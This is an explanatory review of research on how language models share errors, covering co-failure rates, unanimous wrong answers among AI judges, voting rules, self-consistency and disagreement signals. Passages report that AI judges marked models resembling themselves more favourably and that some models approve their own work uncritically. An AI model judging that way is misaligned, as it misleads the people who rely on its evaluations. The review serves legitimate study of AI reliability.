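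Similarity in how two models write may predict their shared errors better than whether the same company made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, which indicates how much structure the texts share, and used shuffled versions of the texts to remove the effects of length and character frequencies. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, pairs with less shared structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten separate benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22). Five-model panels that they selected for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than panels of equal ability.

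### When every model fails

Because figures for pairs of models do not show how often a whole panel is wrong, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any method that picks one of the panel's answers, whether by majority vote or by choosing a model for each question, will get at least this share wrong, because it cannot pick a right answer that no model gave.

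Chen proves that the correlations between pairs do not determine this rate. A small example shows why. Suppose two panels of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Questions on which | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models are right | 60 | 70 |
| Exactly one is wrong | 30 (10 for each model) | 0 |
| Exactly two are wrong | 0 | 30 (10 for each pair) |
| All three are wrong | 10 | 0 |

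In both panels, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 10, so every error correlation is 0.375. Yet the co-failure rate is 10% in Panel A and zero in Panel B. Unanimous answers are right 86% of the time in Panel A and always right in Panel B, but majority votes are right 90% of the time in Panel A and only 70% in Panel B. Someone who knew only the accuracies and correlations could not tell which panel had the more reliable unanimous answers or majority votes.

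Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models that anyone can download. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with no answer options, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that attributes the correlations to one common factor, such as difficulty, predicts that all the models would fail 2.1% of the problems. A more flexible version that fits every pair of models separately predicts 2.3%. Chen concludes that some problems make all the models fail at once, a pattern that no set of pairwise figures can represent.

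The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 such problems. The true co-failure rate could be between about 3% and 8%, and the excess over the first prediction could be between 1.7 and 3.4 times. Faulty answer keys or grading could also contribute, since a wrong key marks every model that solves the problem as having failed. Chen had already replaced one automatic grader because it misread long-winded answers and had understated Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

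The average error correlation among the 67 models on MATH-500 was 0.53, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, they count as about 1.9 independent voters. In a smaller test of 15 models, whether two models came from the same company again made little difference. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them, close to the 0.39 that Kohli found for nine AI judges. On a mix of easier tests, it was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them.

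Multiple-choice questions can hide co-failures. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the co-failure rate was near zero when the models could choose from a list of options. It rose to 12.7% when Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers. Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. If 67 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about 4 in a billion, so a large panel can have almost no co-failures on a multiple-choice test even if many of its members don't know the answer. Most people ask AI systems open questions, so the 12.7% figure is probably closer to their situation. It is less certain than the MATH-500 result in one respect, because five AI judges had to decide which written answers were correct. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.73 to 0.92.

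### Where the shared errors may come from

Researchers suspect four main causes of dependence between AI systems: overlapping training data, training on other models' outputs, similar methods of shaping a model's behavior, and reliance on the same documents when answering. The evidence is strongest for training on other models' outputs, where experimenters can train a model with and without it. For the other three, they mostly have to infer the cause from the models' answers. Kuai and colleagues, for example, say their audit detects dependence but doesn't show where it comes from.

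Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the same public sources, so they could absorb the same errors and gaps. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from rival companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. Overlapping training text would produce this pattern, but so would questions that are hard to answer from any source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. It lists shared data as one possible cause but doesn't test it.

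Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested distillation on programs that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than an identical student trained without a teacher did. Even so, distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

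A language model distilled from another can inherit its errors, but doesn't always. In *ErrOPD* (2026), researchers taught a teacher model to cut lists short after the seventh item, which it then did in 8% of its answers. They trained students from it by two methods. Students penalized for leaving out anything the teacher might write made the error in about 1.5% of 6,400 answers, while those penalized for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write never made it. The planted error was a formatting fault, and neither experiment shows how much of the overlap between commercial models comes from distillation.

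After a model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further to be helpful, often with people rating its answers. This post-training can make a model's answers less varied. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written code varied less than the code in the training data, especially if the model had learned from human ratings. If several companies reward the same kinds of answers, their models could converge, but less variety within each model does not prove that different models give similar answers.

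Creative writing offers some indirect evidence of convergence. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that answers from different model families had grown more alike over three years of releases. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that similarity scores need a suitable comparison. On one common scale, answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, while two quite different ideas in answer to the same prompt score 0.70 to 0.72. A high score may therefore reflect little more than a shared topic. This objection applies less to a trend over time, since the prompts stay the same, but writing similar stories doesn't mean that models make similar errors.

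Systems that read the same documents can share errors even if their training was completely different. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines a system in which several models extract loan conditions from companies' annual reports. All the models receive the same selected passages, prompt and rules. Suppose that each model's answer is the true value plus a shared error and an error of its own:

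$$\text{answer}_i = \text{truth} + \text{shared error} + \text{own error}_i$$

Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels the truth and any error they share, leaving only the difference between their separate errors. Agreement therefore doesn't show how close the models are to the truth. For example, a badly written rule that shifts every answer by the same amount leaves agreement unchanged. Systems that search the web could also share errors, but there seem to be no direct measurements of how often they rely on the same search results.

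Even the wording of a request can create a common pattern of errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* found that when one model answered each question independently, its answers did not tend to be right or wrong in groups. They did when all the questions shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's chance choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Some of the dependence researchers measure may therefore come from their test set-up, and users can also introduce it by giving every system the same misleading prompt.

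### Are better models more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. On HELM, their regression implies that when both models are wrong, an average pair picks the same wrong option 60% of the time. This rises to 74% for two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face the rise is smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that compares two models' agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

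$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A score of 0 means that the models agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. On four-option questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on about 81% of questions. At 50% accuracy, they agree on about 33%. If a pair with 90% accuracy instead agrees on 88% of questions, and a pair with 50% accuracy agrees on 57%, both pairs score about 0.36, so they count as equally similar. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost undecided between A and B count as similar even if one narrowly prefers A and the other B. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more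 similar mistakes.

This similarity also affects AI judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

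Better models might appear more alike simply because they no longer fail easy questions, which leaves their errors concentrated on questions that are unusually hard or have a wrong answer key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models from different families all answered 1900 kJ/mol. The answer key gave 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity in different units. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in the MMLU-Pro answer key had reappeared in later benchmarks that reused its questions.

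A few faulty questions are enough to create the trend. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, the answer key is wrong for 30 of them, and two models make completely independent errors. If each model gives the true answer 60% of the time, they agree on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the one third expected by chance. If each gives the true answer 95% of the time, they agree on about 89%, because nearly all the questions where both are marked wrong are now faulty, and both models usually give the true answer to those. Adjusting for the models' average accuracy does not remove this effect.

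The audit by Kuai and colleagues is less open to this objection, because most of the other models would also miss a question with a wrong answer key, so it would count as difficult. Bad questions therefore probably do not fully explain the excess overlap among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit shows dependence among some strong models, but it does not establish that dependence grows with ability.

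The trend also has exceptions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, had almost unrelated patterns of drift across 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models' patterns correlated at 0.90 on average. This is only one pair, and drift is not the same as giving a wrong answer. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports rising agreement from one generation of models to the next but calls the trend only suggestive, because newer models also differ in size and in whether they can be downloaded. Agreement did not rise across several models that one company released over a few months.

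Common measures of diversity among models partly measure accuracy. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested 20 to 30 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on each of three benchmarks. One measure, the share of questions that two models do not both get right, correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate. A developer who chose models with high scores on this measure would mostly choose weak ones.

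Donghwan Kim's figures also show that whether better models make more of the same errors depends on how the overlap is measured. In groups of three models, higher average accuracy went with fewer joint errors on all three benchmarks (correlations of −0.81 to −0.93). But among questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share that both got wrong tended to be larger in more accurate groups on two of the benchmarks. The correlation was 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 0.39 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It was almost zero on MuSiQue, where models write short answers based on several documents. If errors were independent, this share would shrink as accuracy rose, so chance does not explain the two positive correlations, though hard or faulty questions might.

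Better models can have more strongly correlated errors and still fail together less often. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of expert services, assumes that progress removes errors unique to one model faster than errors all models share. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, including 5% that both get wrong for a shared reason. Two newer models are each wrong on 6%, including 4% that both get wrong for a shared reason. In each pair, the remaining errors are independent.

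| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 20% | 6% |
| Error correlation | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Questions both get wrong | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 9.9% | 4.2% |

An answer that both newer models give is more reliable than one that both older models give, even though the newer models' errors are three times as correlated. But asking a second model now helps less. Agreement halves the older pair's risk of error, from 20% to about 10%, and cuts the newer pair's by less than a third, from 6% to about 4%.

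## How often are AI systems wrong when they all agree?

In published tests, unanimous answers were wrong between less than 1% of the time, on competition mathematics, and 79% of the time, on a very hard set of medical questions. Unanimous answers are usually right more often than split ones, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the task.

### Nine judges and 1,000 sentence pairs

In May 2026, Kohli gave nine models from seven companies pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model labeled 64% to 72% of the pairs correctly.

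All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that verdict was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge dissented, the panel's verdict was right 63.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that if the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than the actual 9.1%. Because of these shared errors, the nine judges' votes were worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

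Kohli also breaks the results down by how evenly the votes divided, which gives the accuracy of each two-way split:

| Vote | Pairs | Majority right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-0 | 319 | 90.9% | nearly 100% |
| 8-1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7-2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6-3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5-4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

The risk of error was 9% when all the systems agreed and 21% when one dissented. This panel therefore did not show the paradox of unanimity, in which a near-unanimous vote is more likely to be right than a unanimous one. Unanimity was the best sign that an answer was correct, though a much weaker sign than it would have been if the systems' errors were independent.

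All nine judges mislabeled the same 51 pairs, but they gave the same wrong label on only 29 of them. On the other 22, their wrong labels differed, so a user would have seen them disagree. The co-failure rate was thus 5.1%, while the judges were unanimously wrong on 2.9% of pairs.

Kohli tried to reduce the correlation between the judges' errors by rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' answers more random, but none of these changes had much effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

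### Does a vote beat the best model?

The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. The vote did worse than the best judge on three other tasks: 77.7% against 84.2% on a second set of sentence pairs, 88.7% against 91.2% on choosing the likelier of two explanations, and 92.7% against 95.5% on choosing the better of two AI replies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that a jury using the median of several judges' scores did not clearly beat its most accurate member on any of seven rating tasks.

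This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because the best judge is known only after someone has marked the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on the second set of sentence pairs, but on the first set it scored 68.3%, below the panel and close to the average judge's score of about 67.5%. Voting would have gained four or five points for a user who didn't know which model suited the task, but nothing for one who had tested the models beforehand.

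A benchmark of Colombian law shows the same pattern with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate that figure somewhat, because a single wrong answer counts as full agreement.

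Shared errors only partly explain why the vote lost. The vote also gave Command R, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It still beat the average model, which scored about 75%, by almost ten points, and only four of the 15 models did better. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which. Manrique and colleagues therefore conclude that gains in reliability must come from better models or from giving them authoritative sources.

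In the same data, however, unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. The rate is 95% if they chose the same wrong option on all five, and higher if they didn't. But the models were unanimous on no more than a third of the questions.

### Cleverer ways of counting

If some judges are better than others, it seems natural to give their votes more weight. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method is the best-known way to do this without an answer key. It starts with the majority verdicts as provisional answers and uses them to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the judges that appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

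When most judges share an error, the method takes that error as the provisional answer and marks down the judges who avoided it. On Kohli's first set of sentence pairs, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Its largest gain over the majority vote was 0.8 points, on the choice of explanations. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, which does require an answer key, gained at most 0.2 points. A third method, borrowed from investment portfolio theory, gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It gained 1.4 points on the AI replies but lost 2.5 on the explanations.

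*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five voting rules on yes-or-no questions. Five downloadable models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, each answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. One rule took the majority answer, and another took the answer given with the highest stated confidence. A third weighted every vote by confidence, and a fourth gave more weight to votes submitted with a prediction that many others would agree.

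The fifth rule, called "surprisingly popular", is designed for questions on which the majority is wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of others to say yes. The remaining 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% of others to say yes because they know most people get it wrong. The average prediction is then 92% for yes and 8% for no. "No" gets 20% of the votes, which is more than predicted, so the rule correctly selects it.

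None of the five rules did better than the others across all the tests, and none reliably beat a single answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule did worst on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level problems. The opposite of its recommendation would have been right 80% of the time. An appendix to the paper describes the rule as a success on these questions, but the scores listed there for individual models, between 8% and 29%, support the poor result in the main text. The rule works only when a minority knows the answer and predicts the majority's mistake. The models predicted one another's votes well, but they included no such minority.

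The same researchers then gave models a task with no right answer: choosing A, B, C or D after each of 10,000 strings of 32 random characters. If the models had nothing in common, their choices would match only as often as their general preferences for certain letters would produce by chance. Several pairs matched more often, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

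Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to built-in tendencies that the models share, since no knowledge could help with random strings. The explanation may be simpler. For instance, two models that both tend to pick an option letter that appears in the string will match without being alike in any deeper way. Either way, the test shows that models can agree when there is nothing to know, but not how much of their agreement on ordinary questions arises this way.

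### One model asked many times

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is cheaper than consulting several models, and many systems treat the consistency of its answers as a confidence score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) audited this practice using 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. The participants asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

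On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate. Its most common answer was right in 48% of cases, compared with 52% for the smaller model.

High agreement was still slightly informative. Based on Ding's figures, GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were right 52% of the time, compared with about 35% for its other answers. But a system that automatically accepted the high-agreement answers would have let through nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

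Part of this consistency depended on the order of the options. In a follow-up with 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options and found that GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. Shuffling the options between repeats would therefore remove some false agreement, but far from all of it. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented questions with the options in eight different orders. Of the answers that language models kept in all eight, between 17.8% and 21.5% were wrong.

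Ding also ran an exploratory check on models from another company, asking three Claude models each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. The most consistent model was again not the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was less consistent but more accurate.

Models from the two companies also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Among the questions given to both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both models missed the same 14, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Given their general preferences for certain letters, about five matches would be expected. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but the one for Opus 4.7 (six matches out of 12) could be due to chance. These numbers are small, and Ding could not control how randomly the Claude models answered.

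How often a consistent answer is wrong depends a great deal on the questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small model, within a system for medical questions. All eight answers matched for 746 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set on which the system did little better than guessing, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

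*NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports better results. It compared several lines of reasoning from the same model, for five models and three benchmarks. When all the lines of reasoning led to the same answer, that answer was generally wrong less than 15% of the time, compared with typically 40% to 70% when few of them agreed.

A model can also agree with itself by approving its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) calls this self-consistency too, although it doesn't involve repeating a question. The paper had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce something to a specification and then judge whether the result met it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then must answer it.

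Models that approved their own work more often also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed in AI answers to clinical questions, even after adjusting for how much medicine the models knew. An agreement score 0.1 higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The study covered only ten models, so this link is suggestive at best. It appeared only in comparisons between models, and a model's consistency on a particular medical concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. The link also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one test, which measures whether a model endorses its own correct answer when the reasoning it gave was incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that some models may just tend to say yes. If so, the study mostly shows that some models review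 answers uncritically, which is still a good reason not to count a model's approval of its own answer as a second vote.

### Wrong answer keys and hand-picked questions

Faulty answer keys inflate these error rates, just as they inflate co-failure rates, and the effect matters most for accurate panels. If 1% of a panel's unanimous answers are wrong and 5% of the answer keys are faulty, the measured error rate will be about 6%, six times the true rate.

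*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looks for benchmark errors by finding questions where models agree on an answer that contradicts the key. On MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images, all usable answers from three models agreed with each other and contradicted the key on 134 questions (8.9%). The paper treats these questions as candidates for correction and does not assume that the models are right, because models also share real errors. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Somebody has to check each question to determine whether the key or the models are wrong.

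For the five Colombian questions that every model missed, such a check gives no clear evidence that all 15 models had learned the same false statement about the law. Manrique and colleagues describe one question as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested legal doctrine. A third was about a resolution whose text the models had not received. In the last two, the correct choice was "both" or "none", and the models chose a concrete option instead.

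Ding also found GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabeled, including one where the answer key was B and every model answered D. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models all missed six of the 46 questions they shared. If all six keys were wrong, and keys were wrong at the same rate in the rest of the benchmark, roughly a third of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers would still be wrong. Faulty keys can therefore explain some of the 48%, but not most of it.

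The most common human label for one of Kohli's sentence pairs is not necessarily the correct one. In 22 of the 51 pairs that all nine judges missed, fewer than half of the annotators chose the most common label. On average, 35% of the annotators gave the same label as the panel. Kohli also deliberately drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 came from that third. Only five came from the third on which people agreed most.

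Ambiguity does not explain all of the errors, however. In about half of the 51 pairs, the judges wrongly saw a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels. This looks like a shared bias. The judges' errors also remained strongly correlated on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Because of ambiguity, the 9.1% error rate probably overstates how often the judges were unanimously and plainly wrong, but their errors are not independent.

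A different objection applies to the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's creators tried out proposed questions on leading AI models and kept those that the models failed. Models can easily do worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions chosen this way, and those tested by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had average scores between 10% and 28%. These scores do show that errors carried over from the models used to select the questions to other models. But a voting rule's score on these 35 questions is very weak evidence of how it would perform on questions not selected for difficulty.

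The same study's commonsense results may also be unreliable. Individual answers from GPT-oss-20B were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answer was right on only 38.9% of the questions. This can happen if many wrong majorities are narrow. But narrow majorities should often flip when the vote is repeated, and in this test they flipped only 1.5% of the time. The two scores may come from different prompts, or the program that extracted the answers may have made errors.

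Most of the models in these studies were old or small by the end of 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had long been superseded, and Qwen3-8B was never a leading model. Stronger models would do better on the same questions and make fewer unanimous errors. Unanimous errors could persist on questions at the limit of the stronger models' ability, as the result for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests, but that result is based on 48 questions.

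### Where agreement did help

*LLMs as a Jury* (July 2026) offers the strongest case for trusting unanimity. Its panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which each solved the same problems separately. For programming, two solutions counted as agreeing if they produced identical outputs for the same inputs. The accuracy of the split votes follows from the panel's overall accuracy (95.6% on MATH-500, for example) together with the other two columns:

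| Task | Unanimous on | Right when unanimous | Right when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94% | 98.5% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 85% | 99.5% | 74% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 53% | 92.5% | 52% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 90% | 95.2% | 53% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 13% | 76.9% | 31% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 70.2% | 23% |

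On every task in the table, a unanimous answer was much more likely to be right than a split one. On mathematics and programming, unanimous answers were also reliable enough for many purposes. All the unanimous answers to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems were correct, though there were only 16. On broad knowledge questions, a unanimous answer was three times as reliable as a split one but still wrong 30% of the time.

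The GPQA figures may be too low. The panel's vote was right on only 37% of the questions, although in Ding's check Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 63% of a smaller selection. The errors that *LLMs as a Jury* describes are written answers rather than multiple-choice selections, so strict matching against the key may have rejected some good answers. Six of the panel's 26 unanimous answers were counted as wrong, but two of those were correct answers in a different format, and a third was the chemistry answer mentioned earlier, in different units from the key. If these three are counted as right, the panel's unanimous answers were right 88% of the time.

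The difference between tasks probably comes mainly from the number of possible wrong answers. A mathematics problem has many, so models that get it wrong will usually give different numbers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so models that get it wrong all give the same answer. This makes yes-or-no questions close to the worst case for anyone who relies on agreement, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favorable case for voting. They also argue that voting works in mathematics because a checker can filter out wrong answers, but the jury's agreement was a good guide without a checker.

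*LLMs as a Jury* turns this into a formula. Suppose that a wrong model falls for one particular tempting answer with probability *s*. For a panel of *M* models,

$$P(\text{unanimous and wrong}) = s^{M} \times P(\text{all } M \text{ wrong})$$

If all four models fail on the same 15% of questions and *s* is 0.9, they will all give the same wrong answer on almost 10% of questions. If *s* is 0.5, that share drops to about 1%, and the models will disagree on nearly all the questions they all get wrong. A version of this calculation that allows for several tempting wrong answers came within about one percentage point, on average, of the measured rate on seven benchmarks. The measured rate of shared wrong answers was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options.

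*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if wrong answers are spread evenly over at least two alternatives, any answer with more than half of the votes must be correct, because no single wrong answer can reach that share. In practice, errors were more concentrated. When the most common answer was wrong, it typically accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of all the wrong answers. Ding's data fit the same explanation. For every model and prompt tested, self-consistency was a better guide to correctness on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on four-option GPQA questions.

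Using different models also helped on some tasks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a vote of the jury's four models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a vote over 32 answers from Qwen3-235B alone. The other three models may have been better at these problems, but mixed panels also beat repeated answers by 12 to 17 points when *LLMs as a Jury* compared panels of equal average ability. That advantage almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

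The nurse with a question about two drugs can't rely on the 99.5% figure from competition mathematics. Her question is more like the knowledge tests, because it has two possible answers and all five systems may have learned the relevant facts from the same sources. Someone who runs such a panel regularly can measure its error rate on questions from their field with known answers. *LLMs as a Jury* estimates that a few hundred such questions are enough to predict how a panel's votes will behave.

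## How well does disagreement between systems flag wrong answers?

Disagreement between models is a moderately good sign that an answer is wrong, and usually a better one than a single model's inconsistency. It is most useful for catching errors that a model repeats every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong all twenty times it was asked, so the mistake could be exposed only by comparing its answers with something outside the model.

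The idea of using disagreement to flag uncertainty is older than language models. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed "query by committee", in which several models learn from the same examples and then ask a human to label the cases they disagree on most. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles, which train several neural networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar applied a related idea to language models. Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers from one model, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 to detect answers that a model had made up.

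### Scoring a warning signal

Researchers usually grade such signals by AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 1, and anything below 0.5 points the wrong way. For a signal that simply flags an answer or doesn't,

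$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{share of wrong answers flagged} - \text{share of right answers flagged}}{2}$$

Treating any dissent among Kohli's nine judges as a warning would have flagged 90% of the panel's wrong verdicts but also 60% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.65.

The share of flagged answers that are wrong depends partly on how often the model errs, which AUROC does not take into account. A flag that catches 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.8. If the model errs on half of its questions, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong, but if it errs on 5%, only 17% are.

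### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy compares answers from a single model, so it can miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Tan and colleagues (2025), as reported in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), drew fifteen answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors on which the answers varied and 0.46 for errors that the model repeated every time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a similar contrast across twelve combinations of model and test, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that appear in only some runs and 0.34 to 0.55 for stable ones.

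These contrasts are partly circular, as *The Detectability Gap* acknowledges. If researchers select the errors on which a model never varied, a measure of variation is bound to miss them. The more important question is how common such errors are, and newer models may be more prone to repeating a wrong answer. Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, taking eight answers per problem, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, reasoning raised this rate from 38% to 51%, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). Repeated sampling therefore gave less warning of errors when reasoning was on, though the models also made fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from about 37% to 14% on average.

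*The DECK Taxonomy* divides errors further, by whether the model repeats them and whether it assigned their words a high probability. Each of the four resulting types calls for a different mix of detectors.

### Comparing answers across models

The score that Hamidieh and colleagues published in April 2026 compares one model's answers with those of other models. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these lists to measure how dissimilar any two answers are. Between-model uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between the first model's answers and the other models' answers, minus the first model's within-model uncertainty.

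Suppose a user repeatedly asks four models when a treaty was signed. Models A and B always say 1648, C always says 1658, and D always says 1684. Two answers count as fully similar if the dates match and fully dissimilar if they don't. Model A's within-model uncertainty is 0 because it gives the same date each time the question is repeated. Its answers match B's but differ from C's and D's, so their average dissimilarity from the other models' answers is two thirds, and A's between-model uncertainty is 0.67.

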